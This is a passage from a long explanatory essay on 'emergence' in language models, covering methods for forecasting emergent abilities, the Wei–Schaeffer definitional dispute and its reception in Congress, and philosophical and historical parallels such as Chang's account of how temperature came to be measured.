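Snell and colleagues noticed that finetuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, moves $E$ to a higher loss, so weaker models start to succeed. More examples move it further. In an invented example, $E$ is 2.4 after finetuning on 4,000 examples, 2.3 after 1,000 and 2.2 after 250, so it falls by 0.1 each time the number of examples is divided by four. It takes about five such steps to get from 4,000 examples to the four that might fit in a prompt, so a model without finetuning should start to succeed at a loss of 1.9. Snell and colleagues used a slightly more flexible formula, in which $E$ depends on a power of the logarithm of the number of examples.

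They fitted it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then left out the better versions of the small model to see how early they could have made the forecast. For MMLU and maths problems, they needed about a quarter of the compute required for the ability to appear, but for tests of common sense and grammar they needed about half.

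On the maths problems, however, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the figure of a quarter comes from the earlier success. Snell and colleagues also chose their formula by comparing formulas on the same four tests, so those tests can't independently confirm the choice. And they picked tests on which larger models were already known to succeed, so the study couldn't show whether the method would predict an ability that never appears. The results therefore support the method's forecasts of *when* an ability will appear much more than any forecast of *whether* it will.

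Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. All three sizes of Llama 2 failed almost completely at a set of hard programming problems. The researchers predicted that a larger model with the same training data would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed. The loss at that predicted size was only about 0.15 nats lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's, so an error of 0.1 nats is substantial at this scale.

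### Proxy tasks and expert solutions

Researchers can also measure something easier that correlates with the ability. In *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how well models would use tools such as search engines, which early versions can't do at all. They compared existing models' scores on 42 simpler tests with their scores on tool use. From the tests most closely related to tool use, they chose six and checked how strongly random variation in training affected them.

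They then used the six tests to rank five models partway through training, and compared this with the models' final ranking on tool use. The six tests put one of the ten pairs in the wrong order, while perplexity got four wrong. A random ranking would do as well as the six tests about 4% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of their method, and the other two got two and four pairs wrong. Six of the ten pairs were also easy, because one model had trained on about seven times as much text as the other. A ranking also doesn't show when any of the models will begin to use tools, although the title describes the work as predicting emergent abilities.

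Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model the worked solution to a problem and measured how well it predicted each token. The idea is that a model may be able to follow a solution before it can write one. They had 80 ways to turn these predictions into a number and used only early data to choose among them, which avoids choosing a metric because it fits the result they were trying to forecast.

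Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of one training run to forecast a model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from compute. Their method was the most accurate on five of the ten tests. They forecast much further ahead than Snell and colleagues could, but the problem was easier because accuracy had already begun to follow a trend they could extend. They haven't shown that the method works for accuracy on hard reasoning problems, where early versions of a model all score about the same.

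### A forecast that counts false alarms

Howe's own test was the strictest, though it used tiny models. It tried to forecast induction, the copying that induction heads do, which first requires a component that attends to the previous token. In 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, this component formed about 975 steps before the model could copy well, or roughly 15% of the time the model took to learn. Howe's rule was that once the component reached a certain strength, induction would follow 825 to 1,125 steps later.

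Howe recorded the rule before training new models. It was right in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. It also gave no false alarms in models that couldn't learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. A rule based on the loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

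Howe then tried to break the rule with a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons. As Howe had predicted, the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs in which the model couldn't learn induction. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in the copying itself, removed these false alarms. The gap of 975 steps also depended on the training settings, so Howe replaced it with a ratio, predicting that induction would arrive at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. The ratio was right in 5 of 5 new runs, which is encouraging but not much evidence, because a rule that is right 70% of the time would have a 17% chance of getting all five right.

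Zhao and colleagues found that random seeds matter, so a forecast from model size alone can only give the odds that an ability will appear. Howe's rule can be used to forecast a particular run, but only if we know which component the model needs first, and for most abilities nobody does.

### Abilities that nobody thought to measure

| Method | What researchers need beforehand | What they can forecast |
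|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | A test, and a model with the same training text that has already passed the threshold | When later models will start to beat chance |
| Repeated attempts (Hu and colleagues) | A way to check answers, and small models that sometimes succeed | How a rare ability will grow |
| Finetuning (Snell and colleagues) | Examples of the task | When an ability will appear, if it does |
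| Proxy tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Other models' scores on the task | Which of several models will do better |
| Worked solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Problems with solutions | How a known ability will grow |
| Internal precursor (Howe) | Knowledge of what the model must learn first | Whether and when an ability will appear in one run |

Nobody can supply what the middle column lists for an ability they haven't thought of. Suppose a future model can identify the author of an anonymous letter from its style, and nobody has a test for this. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the model's overall loss might give no hint of the ability. Someone has to suspect that models might learn to do this before they can collect letters and try any method in the table.

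People can forecast that new models will have surprising abilities without forecasting which ones. PaLM was the first model to clearly beat chance on dozens of the tasks in Wei and colleagues' catalogue. If this was true of so many tasks that people had written down, it was probably also true of some that nobody had written down. But extending this to larger models assumes that the trend will continue.

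A theory that derived a model's abilities from its training text might do better. Gu and colleagues took a step in this direction with their theory of memorization, which predicts how a threshold moves with model size, but they too had to choose which facts to ask about.

### Which questions need a prediction?

A descriptive definition is enough for studying models that already exist. Researchers can use one to ask how many tests show a jump, whether the jump remains under another metric, or whether something inside the model changed at the same time. Lourie and colleagues needed clear categories, but no forecast, to count 18 smooth curves among 46. Another team could dispute that count by sorting the same curves again.

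Someone who has to act before a larger model exists needs a predictive definition. Snell and colleagues mention the worry that future models might write malicious software. A company that wants safeguards ready in time has to know whether its next model will be able to do this, and it can't work that out from a list of past jumps. It also needs a method that forecasts far enough ahead. If the next model will use ten times as much compute, a method that works only up to four times is not enough.

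Researchers also need predictions to test an explanation of why abilities appear, because anyone can adjust one to fit jumps that have already happened. Howe's first rule, for example, looked almost perfect until the new language showed what was missing.

Some decisions do not require knowing when an ability will appear. A team choosing between two sets of training text only has to know which one will produce the better model. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted which of two such sets would let models beat chance on MMLU sooner. A regulator may care less about the typical model than about the best one that somebody could build with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper limit on performance from the scores of many existing models, without forecasting what any single model will do.

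## Why do disputes about emergence continue after the definitions are known?

Some disputes about emergence continue because people keep finding new evidence. Billon and Vellozzo call a dispute persistent only if the evidence has hardly changed and both sides have had time to share it and examine each other's arguments. They think several decades should be enough. By this standard, the dispute over emergent abilities in language models isn't persistent, because researchers have published new experiments every year since 2022. The dispute over Yudkowsky's essay comes closer, because people were still arguing about it in 2025, eighteen years after he wrote it, with few facts that his first readers lacked.

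New evidence can't fully explain these disputes, though. Wei and colleagues published a definition of emergent abilities in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues published a narrower one in 2023. Yet people still treat a result about one sense of the word as a result about another, and some who know all the senses argue about which one the word should refer to.

### How emergent abilities came to be "debunked"

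On 14 December 2023, six members of the US House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, about the scientific merit of research for the agency's new AI safety institute. CSET reports that they called the work on emergent abilities "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", and takes them to mean Wei and colleagues' paper. As evidence, the members cited the 22 May 2023 version of the preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues.

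Those experiments support a narrower conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by rescoring GPT-3's answers on two arithmetic tasks and LaMDA's on some multiple-choice tasks. They had no access to PaLM, which accounted for most of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks in Wei and colleagues' catalogue. They also didn't test GPT-4, so their results could not debunk claims about it.

The phrase "rigorous statistical analysis" describes some parts of the work better than others. Schaeffer and colleagues improved the statistics by asking GPT-3 many more questions, which showed that even its smaller versions sometimes added correctly. They also suggested that some reported jumps might be flukes, because among so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few will look emergent by chance. But they didn't estimate how many. They put the number of combinations at about a million,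 although the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

Even if every jump had been explained away, that would have refuted only the claim that abilities appear abruptly and unpredictably. GPT-3's three-digit addition would still be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the smaller versions could hardly do it. CSET also describes an older sense, in which a system is emergent if its behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. In that sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, since programmers design only its basic structure and the way it learns. One person could therefore say that emergent abilities are everywhere and another that they have been debunked, and both could cite a respectable source.

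The claim had become stronger before it reached Congress. The preprint's title ends in a question mark, but Stanford HAI left the question mark out of its headline in May 2023. The preprint's lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", which no experiment in the paper tested. The committee members may never have seen the Stanford article, but the paper itself contains claims of different strengths. The published version claims without qualification in one caption that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics", but in the section on limitations it claims only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages".

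The short version was still in use in March 2026, when slides for a Stanford reading group included the question "Is this real?" and gave the answer of Schaeffer and colleagues as "no". Lack of space hardly justifies this, since Quanta Magazine needed only a few sentences to explain that "emergent" meant a sudden, unpredictable jump, report that such jumps vanish under a different metric, and add that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea.

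### Do the same people use both senses?

Critics of emergence sometimes accuse its defenders of a motte-and-bailey argument, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here, the modest claim would be that a whole has properties its parts lack. The LessWrong commenter who brought up the two oranges made this accusation about consciousness and neurons. Another reader replied that the people who hold the modest view mostly dislike the bold one. If that's right, most people who defend the modest claim aren't retreating from the bold one.

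Supporting the accusation requires a specific person who makes the bold claim and then retreats to the modest one when criticized. In *Is Emergence Magic?*, part of the discussion of *Emergence Spirals*, a commenter offered as an example Steven Johnson's remark that emergence is "magical". But Johnson explained the remark in the same answer, before anyone had objected, so he wasn't retreating.

The same commenter pointed out that some writers call a termite mound emergent but not a computer, although a computer also does things that none of its parts can do. The commenter concluded that these writers were worshipping a mystery. A simpler explanation is that termites build without an architect, while computers have designers. The writers may have been using another modest sense of the word, behaviour without central control.

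The post *Emergence Spirals* uses two definitions of emergence. The first is about complexity and alignment. Under the second, a system is emergent if some friction disturbs it, it settles into a new balance, and that balance becomes the basis for something new. A slime mould that grows an efficient network of tubes between food sources, much like Tokyo's railways, seems to fit the first definition as soon as the network exists. It fits the second only if something else then builds on the network. Having two definitions makes the post harder to assess, but neither is an easier position to defend when the other is challenged.

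Wei and colleagues are the clearest case of the same people using "emergence" in both a modest and a bold sense, since they went straight from their definition to the claim about unpredictability. But when critics challenged that claim, Wei defended it and didn't say he had meant only the definition.

Critics of emergent abilities can fit the pattern too. In May 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The published paper was more cautious, but he may have become more careful in the meantime.

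Hoel's work on causal emergence is another possible example. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson wrote that Hoel and others claimed to have discovered that "scientific reductionism is false", then restated the claim "more precisely" as one about causation at higher levels. Both wordings are Aaronson's, so although the second seems more modest, they show how a critic understood Hoel and aren't evidence that Hoel switched from a bold claim to a modest one.

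So the accusation is weak against these individuals, but something similar can happen between groups. Suppose a critic writes an essay attacking people who treat emergence as a mysterious force. Most replies come from careful readers, who explain that by "emergent" they mean only properties of a whole that its parts lack. The critic thinks they have retreated to a weaker claim, while they think the critic has invented an opponent. Both sides can be honestly reporting what they have seen, and the argument can start again whenever someone new reads the essay.

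### What the word brought with it from physics

Neural network researchers borrowed the idea of emergence from physics long before large language models existed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes how John Hopfield suggested in 1982 that stable memories might arise spontaneously from many simple components acting together. His claim was about collective behaviour and didn't require anything to appear suddenly as a network grew.

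The newer sense developed around 2021. That year, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that machine-learning systems often show "spontaneously emergent capabilities", and cited two papers. One of them, the GPT-3 paper, apparently doesn't contain the word "emergent". In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defined emergence as qualitative change caused by an increase in scale. He credited Anderson's *More Is Different* as his inspiration, though that essay never uses the word. Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition and also credited Anderson. Schaeffer and colleagues opened their reply with Anderson as well, so both sides of the dispute cite the same essay.

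Wei and colleagues also took the term "phase transition" from physics, but their explanation of it, as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by studying smaller systems, isn't true of phase transitions in general. Physicists can estimate the critical temperature of a large magnet by simulating small grids of spins and extrapolating from the results. Taken seriously, the comparison with physics should therefore make people more hopeful about forecasting models' abilities.

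Krakauer and colleagues point out two other differences. In a magnet, temperature alone controls the transition. A language model's scale combines billions of interdependent parameters with a huge body of text, even if a chart shows it as one axis. It is also unclear whether a model's abilities have distinct phases, as water does with ice, liquid and steam.

The press added further meanings. CSET quotes a voiceover from the television programme *60 Minutes* saying that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", and comments that no scientific definition of emergence ever included models teaching themselves. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in large AI experiments warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Readers could take "emergent" to mean sudden, untrained, or just new, and each meaning gives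 a different reason for concern. There may be no time to prepare for a sudden ability, but careful testing might find a merely untrained one early.

The word can also make people suspicious. In Petter Holme's *Emergence: Profoundly trivial* (2022), an invented dialogue, one speaker complains that emergence "blends too well" with holism and astral travel. A reader who makes that association may expect a paper on emergent abilities to be mystical, even though the one by Wei and colleagues mostly plots test scores. These examples show that the word and its associations spread together, but not how many people changed their minds because of those associations.

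### Arguing about what the word should mean

People sometimes know that they are using a word differently and argue anyway, because they care what it ends up meaning. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. For example, two sports fans may agree about every race a champion racehorse ran but argue about whether it was an athlete, because one applies "athlete" to animals and the other doesn't. Each fan's statement may be true in their own sense of the word, but each is also urging the other to adopt that sense, and they can't both succeed. If a newspaper is about to choose the greatest athletes of the century, the horse's place on the list depends on which sense the newspaper adopts.

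Such a dispute is verbal by Chalmers's test because the parties disagree only about what to call the horse, which they can openly acknowledge.

Krakauer and colleagues propose reserving "emergence" for good performance that comes with new, simplified representations inside a model. They argue that emergence matters in science because it makes description and control much easier, as when an engineer builds a bridge without using quantum mechanics. They think this idea is missing from almost all discussions of language models. They consider more familiar terms such as "learning", "compression" and perhaps "development" adequate for most of what researchers now call emergent.

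Opponents of Krakauer and colleagues could appeal to established usage. Krakauer and colleagues themselves note that Berti and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with sudden improvement. But Berti and colleagues found those papers by searching for "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model", which favoured researchers who had already adopted Wei and colleagues' phrase. This makes the review weaker evidence about usage than it seems. Current usage also can't refute a proposal to change it.

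Krakauer and colleagues similarly propose reserving the term "emergent intelligence" for systems that solve a broad range of problems using compact, reusable ideas. In their view, a calculator is capable but not intelligent because it can't draw analogies between its functions or easily adapt them to new purposes. By this standard, a language model could outperform every human at mathematics and still not be intelligent if it relied on a vast collection of separate tricks. Someone who measures intelligence by results would disagree, and higher test scores would not settle their disagreement.

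Arguments like these are worth having when something depends on the word. Suppose a law required companies to report any "emergent capability" of a new model. A company whose model had slowly become good at finding security flaws would have to report it under Wei and colleagues' definition, but perhaps not under Schaeffer and colleagues'. Arguing about the word could then affect who has to report what, though it would be better to write the intended condition into the law. Two researchers who have seen the same test scores have much less to gain from arguing about the word, since they can describe the scores without it.

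Evidence can help decide which sense to adopt. Two teams could apply Krakauer and colleagues' criterion to the same models and see how often they agree. If they rarely agreed, the proposal would need clearer rules. Researchers could also compare models that have equal test scores but differ in whether they meet the criterion. If the models that met it did better on unfamiliar problems, that would be a good reason to have a word for what they share. The word still wouldn't have to be "emergence", because a new term could name the same property without confusing people who know the old one.

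Billon and Vellozzo use a mathematical dispute, the Functions Controversy, to show that arguments about how to understand a term can end in progress. In the eighteenth century, Jean d'Alembert wanted functions to have a single formula, while Leonhard Euler also allowed curves drawn freely by hand. Mathematicians later chose a broader definition, in which any rule that assigns one output to each input is a function. They adopted it partly because it was useful in studying heat and vibration. No proposed definition of emergence has yet proved so useful that people with other definitions felt they had to adopt it.

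### Can every sense keep its own label?

Researchers could also stop arguing over what the word should mean and say which sense they are using. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, take this approach to the term "large language model". They think nobody can impose a single definition on so many fields, so authors should state or cite their own. They also ask researchers to specify what they mean by "emergent properties", for which they found at least four senses.

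Two of the definitions are almost opposites. Some researchers call a property emergent if a model has it without being explicitly trained for it, while others use the word for what a model has learned from its training text. Tracing a skill to examples in that text would therefore be evidence against emergence in the first sense and for it in the second. If the two senses had separate names, both groups could accept the same result without arguing.

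Rogers and Luccioni also split the first sense in two. A property might be emergent because the training text contained nothing relevant to it, or only because the developers didn't know about the relevant text. ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, which might have surprised its developers, but the web is full of records of chess games. If such cases count, they write, training a model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". They knew of no evidence for emergence in the stricter sense, partly because nobody had a good method for linking a model's answers to its training text.

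Other fields manage with several senses of the same word. A statistician can call a difference significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and a doctor can call the same difference insignificant because no patient would notice it. They understand each other as long as they say which sense they mean. One commenter in *Is Emergence Magic?* thought that labelling weak and strong emergence would likewise have saved "a lot of trouble" in the dispute with Yudkowsky.

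Disputes continue because readers lose track of which statement is the definition. Wei and colleagues printed their definition on a line of its own, but Schaeffer and colleagues praised a longer version, which includes a claim about prediction, as crisp. They then combined it with another group's remark that performance can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly", and concluded that emergent abilities have two defining properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Neither property is in the definition that Wei and colleagues set apart.

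A descriptive label would probably keep its meaning longer than a technical one. "Jumps under exact-match scoring" is clumsy, but a journalist who shortens it to "jumps" loses less than one who shortens "emergent in Wei's sense" to "emergent". Readers can also see from the full label that the jump might change under a different metric.

### Has the confusion delayed research?

Plenty of evidence shows that people have confused different senses of "emergence". Researchers have used the word for nearly opposite properties, and the committee members treated results about certain jumps as a judgment on a whole line of research. CSET says that confusion has often "hampered" conversations about emergent capabilities among journalists, researchers and members of Congress, though that doesn't necessarily mean it has held up experiments.

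Rogers and Luccioni go further, arguing that loose talk of emergent properties, along with other exaggerated claims about language models, has helped to make research less varied and more dependent on industry, and has made theories of language seem irrelevant. They cite a 180% increase in industry's presence at conferences on language processing, but this doesn't show that the word "emergent" contributed to the increase. They also report an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which would keep most universities out whatever anyone called its abilities.

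The dates don't suggest that the ambiguity delayed research for long. Wei and colleagues published their preprint in June 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues challenged it ten months later. Other groups soon tested new metrics, random seeds and thresholds in the loss. The ambiguity may even have attracted researchers, since a paper about a possible mirage is more inviting than one about scoring rules. Nobody knows how quickly researchers would have done the same work if the word had been clearer.

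Better evidence would come from particular projects. For example, someone could look for researchers who abandoned a study because they thought Schaeffer and colleagues had disproved every kind of emergence, or for two teams that repeated the same experiment because they had described it in different terms. A survey of papers that cite the 2023 result could count how many apply it to a sense of emergence it didn't test. That would measure the confusion more precisely, but someone would still have to ask what the researchers did next to find out whether the confusion wasted any time.

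## Must a term be defined before it can be used in research?

Researchers can often use a term before defining it. The philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1966 that people can know that something is an instance of a kind without being able to define the kind. He was criticizing Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues asks people what courage or holiness is and isn't satisfied with examples. Geach attributed two claims to Socrates, both quoted in Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (2020), and called the combination the Socratic fallacy. One is that nobody can know that a word applies to something without being able to give a general criterion for applying it. The other is that examples are no use for finding out what the word means.

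Geach argued that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them. A child can know that a sparrow is a bird without being able to say what makes something a bird. Geach once heard a philosopher refuse to accept that a proper name is a word unless someone rigorously defined "word". By the same reasoning, a critic who won't discuss whether superconductivity is emergent until a physicist defines "emergent" is asking too much.

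But Geach's defence requires people to agree on either examples or a criterion. If they agree on examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can use it to check examples. If they agree on neither, Geach thought the discussion was futile, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing. This is a real danger with emergence. Sartenaer complains that scientists in almost every field now present their own subject, from quantum entanglement to ecosystems, as a model case, and that the cases are so varied that it is hard to see what they share.

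Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made the mistake. In one dialogue he accepts that soldiers who hold their position are brave, and asks what they have in common with other brave people, which looks like learning from examples. Wolfsdorf still thinks Plato meant the strict principle. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato by arguing that he thought knowledge requires an explanation. On this reading, without a definition one can't *know* that an example is genuine, but one can still use examples to look for a definition. This approach suits research well, because a researcher who accepts an example provisionally can drop it later.

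### Pointing at samples

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how a word can pick out a kind before anyone knows its nature. Roughly, people point at samples and use the word for whatever is of the same kind. Kripke suggested that "gold" could refer to the substance that all, or almost all, of the samples are made of, since a few might be fool's gold. People used the word long before scientists discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79. On this view, an ancient Greek goldsmith who called another metal gold would have been wrong, even if nobody at the time could have told the difference.

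People could try the same with emergence by pointing at magnets, superconductors and flocks of birds, calling whatever these have in common "emergence", and leaving scientists to find out what that is.

Pointing at samples can settle what a term refers to only if the samples share something important. Putnam noted that people had used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Samples can also have too much in common. A gold ring is a piece of gold, but also of metal and of jewellery, so someone who points at it needs some idea of which similarity matters. Magnets and flocks both lack a leader, and in both the whole has properties that no part has. Pointing at them doesn't settle which of these features "emergence" refers to.

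Good samples also do not guarantee that a supposed common cause exists. Chemists agreed about countless examples of burning, but the phlogiston they once used to explain them did not exist.

### How thermometers and temperature corrected each other

Researchers began studying temperature without a definition and succeeded. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells the story in a 2004 book, which NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarize with many of its figures. The researchers faced a circular problem, because building an accurate thermometer requires knowing how much a liquid expands as it gets hotter, and finding that out requires an accurate thermometer.

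People first judged temperature by sensation. Liquid in a glass tube usually rose when things felt hotter, so they had reason to trust the tube. They then came to trust it over their hands when the two disagreed. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the liquid in the tube stays at the same level. Chang argues that a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough for people to trust it, but may contradict it in particular cases.

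Such a tube only shows which of two things is hotter. To assign numbers to temperatures, people needed fixed points, things that are always at the same temperature. Early proposals included the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standards.

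Boiling water was a better choice, but its temperature also varied. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water boiled at 112 °C. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100 °C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead, which worked much better. Around 1880, John Aitken found that steam is reliable only because air normally contains dust. Without dust, steam can cool below the usual temperature without condensing.

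The fixed points didn't determine the scale between them. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury read 50, the alcohol read 44 and the water 26. To find out which was right, De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature should be, and mercury came closest. But as John Dalton objected, the calculation assumed that heating water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and nobody could check this without already having the right thermometer.

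In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault avoided the problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if the type is accurate. According to NYU, mercury thermometers failed this test. In a bath where an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5 °C and one made with ordinary glass read 354 °C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers that contained air at different densities. Up to about 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

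Regnault's test assumed little more than that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. It did not prove that air thermometers were right, since they could all have shared the same error, and a thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower at about 320 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes his choice as a trained judgement that the agreement was good enough to support further work.

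A definition that did not depend on any particular substance came only afterwards. In 1854, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by what a perfect heat engine would do. If the engine takes in heat $Q_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and gives off heat $Q_2$ at temperature $T_2$, then

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2}=\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and James Joule approached the definition through real gases. They measured how much a gas cools when it flows through a narrow opening (an ideal gas would not cool) and used the results to correct the air thermometer. The correction was small, about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

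This was circular too, because the size of the correction depends on the true temperature. NYU gives a version from 1887:

$$pv=(1-\varphi)RT,\qquad \varphi=0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3$$

Here $p$ is the pressure of the air, $v$ is its volume, $R$ is a constant, $p_0$ is standard pressure and $T_0$ is the temperature of melting ice. The correction $\varphi$ measures how far real air departs from an ideal gas. $T$ and $\varphi$ are each needed to calculate the other, but a physicist can start with a guess for $T$. Suppose the physicist is measuring boiling water at standard pressure and the guess is 0.37 degrees too high. Since $\varphi$ is only about 0.0005, the guess hardly affects it, and the new value of $T$ is wrong by about 0.0005 degrees. Another round reduces the error further. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration, in which researchers use an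 imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

Thomson defined temperature about 250 years after the first thermometers, and people had made good use of the concept in the meantime. In 1785, a Pennsylvania newspaper printed the right temperature, in degrees, for adding rennet to milk when making cheese. Anyone with a thermometer could follow the advice and see whether it worked.

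### Does emergence have what temperature had?

Before temperature had a good definition, researchers had samples they agreed on, instruments whose readings they could compare, and ways to find errors. Researchers studying emergence have some of these in some fields.

Physics comes closest to having agreed examples of emergence. According to *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019), philosophers have accepted many of the examples that physicists call emergent. There is less agreement about what isn't emergent. Rizi remarks that few people would call the brown made by mixing red and green paint emergent, although a physicist who tried to explain the mixture using quantum mechanics would hardly find it trivial. Someone who thinks emergence is about difficult derivations might therefore count the brown paint as emergent.

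Physicists can also check their measurements of some emergent behaviour. They can simulate a magnet only as a grid of limited size, and each size gives a slightly different curve for the magnetization. Theory predicts how to rescale these curves so that they all coincide. If they don't, the physicist may have the wrong critical temperature or exponent. Rizi lists this among the checks on where emergence begins. But it applies only near a critical point, so it can't show whether the temperature of a gas is emergent, as Rizi thinks it is. In a preprint, Rizi also complains that many papers are precise until they reach something they can't model or measure, and then use the word "emergence" in place of a model or measurement.

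Almost everyone agrees that an awake adult is conscious and a stone isn't, but these are samples of consciousness, not of emergence. To use consciousness as a sample of strong emergence, people would first have to agree that it can't be deduced from physical facts, and they dispute that.

Consciousness is hard to measure. Researchers can compare brain recordings with what people say they experienced. But if a recording suggests that a patient was conscious during an operation and the patient remembers nothing, either the recording was misleading or the patient has forgotten, and there may be no third method that everyone trusts to decide which. Sherry (2011) nevertheless argues that temperature is a good model for thinking about whether mental attributes are quantities.

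*on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a post by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests that researchers could start by studying conscious and unconscious phenomena, looking for common factors behind them and measuring those, without insisting that any of the factors is consciousness itself. This could teach us a lot about sleep and anaesthesia. It would not settle the dispute about strong emergence, because both sides could accept every measurement.

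In machine learning, researchers dispute even the best-known example of emergence. Rizi treats language models' ability to do arithmetic as a digital counterpart of temperature, because both appear only at a sufficient scale. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that such gains in ability have much to do with emergence, and Schaeffer and colleagues made them look gradual by changing the metric.

Exact match and token edit distance can give different results for the same model and both be correct, because they measure different things. This differs from the disagreement between the mercury and alcohol thermometers, which couldn't both be correct because they were supposed to measure one quantity. The METR post makes a related point about ability in general. If one model is better at programming in Python and another at translating Latin, which one is more capable depends on which tasks someone cares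 about, so a single number is unlikely to describe capability as well as it describes temperature.

Regnault's test is still useful if researchers apply it to one metric at a time. They can ask whether an ability still looks sudden when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes didn't look sudden with a different seed, so calling an ability sudden based on one model of each size fails the test. The share of successful runs among hundreds would be a much better measurement.

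Agreement between different methods would help too. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and other methods gave much lower figures. Chang, in a passage that NYU quotes, says each rival method was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Similarly, a jump that appears in exact-match scores, the loss and a model's internal structure is more convincing than one that appears in the scores alone. Such agreement is not proof, because different methods can agree by tracking separate things that usually occur together.

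So part of Yudkowsky's complaint about the word still holds. It is unreasonable to dismiss researchers only because they can't define "emergent", but we can ask them for clear examples, something they can measure, and what would show that they were wrong. The cheesemakers of 1785 could have given all of these for temperature, and a physicist can give them for a magnet near its critical temperature, but someone who says only that the mind is emergent can't.

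### Replacing a rough term with a sharper one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a middle course, which he called explication, between defining a term at the start and never defining it. One first clarifies how a rough term is meant to be used, through "informal explanations and examples" (Carnap, quoted in De Benedetto 2023), and then replaces it with a more exact term for a particular purpose.

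An explication is needed only when the rough term isn't clear enough for the job, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Carnap judged the replacement by four standards, and temperature meets them all. It is similar to the old idea of warmth, because things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. It is exact because a thermometer gives a number, and fruitful because it appears in laws, such as those for gases. It is also fairly simple. Carnap used simplicity only to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes.

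The new term may not apply to all the same cases as the old one. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because this helped their research. In 2006, astronomers defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets, a result that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* calls largely unproblematic.

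One rough term can also have several good replacements. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a theory, they might mean that it makes the theory more probable, or that it makes the theory probable enough to accept. An experiment that raises a theory's probability from 10% to 30% confirms it only in the first sense. Carnap separated these two meanings and showed that an apparent paradox about confirmation came from mixing them.

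Several people have offered replacements for "emergent". *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) mentions a test by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. The test depends on whether a system's behaviour surprises an observer who knows how the system was designed. It is simple but not very exact, because a simulation that surprises someone once may not surprise them again.

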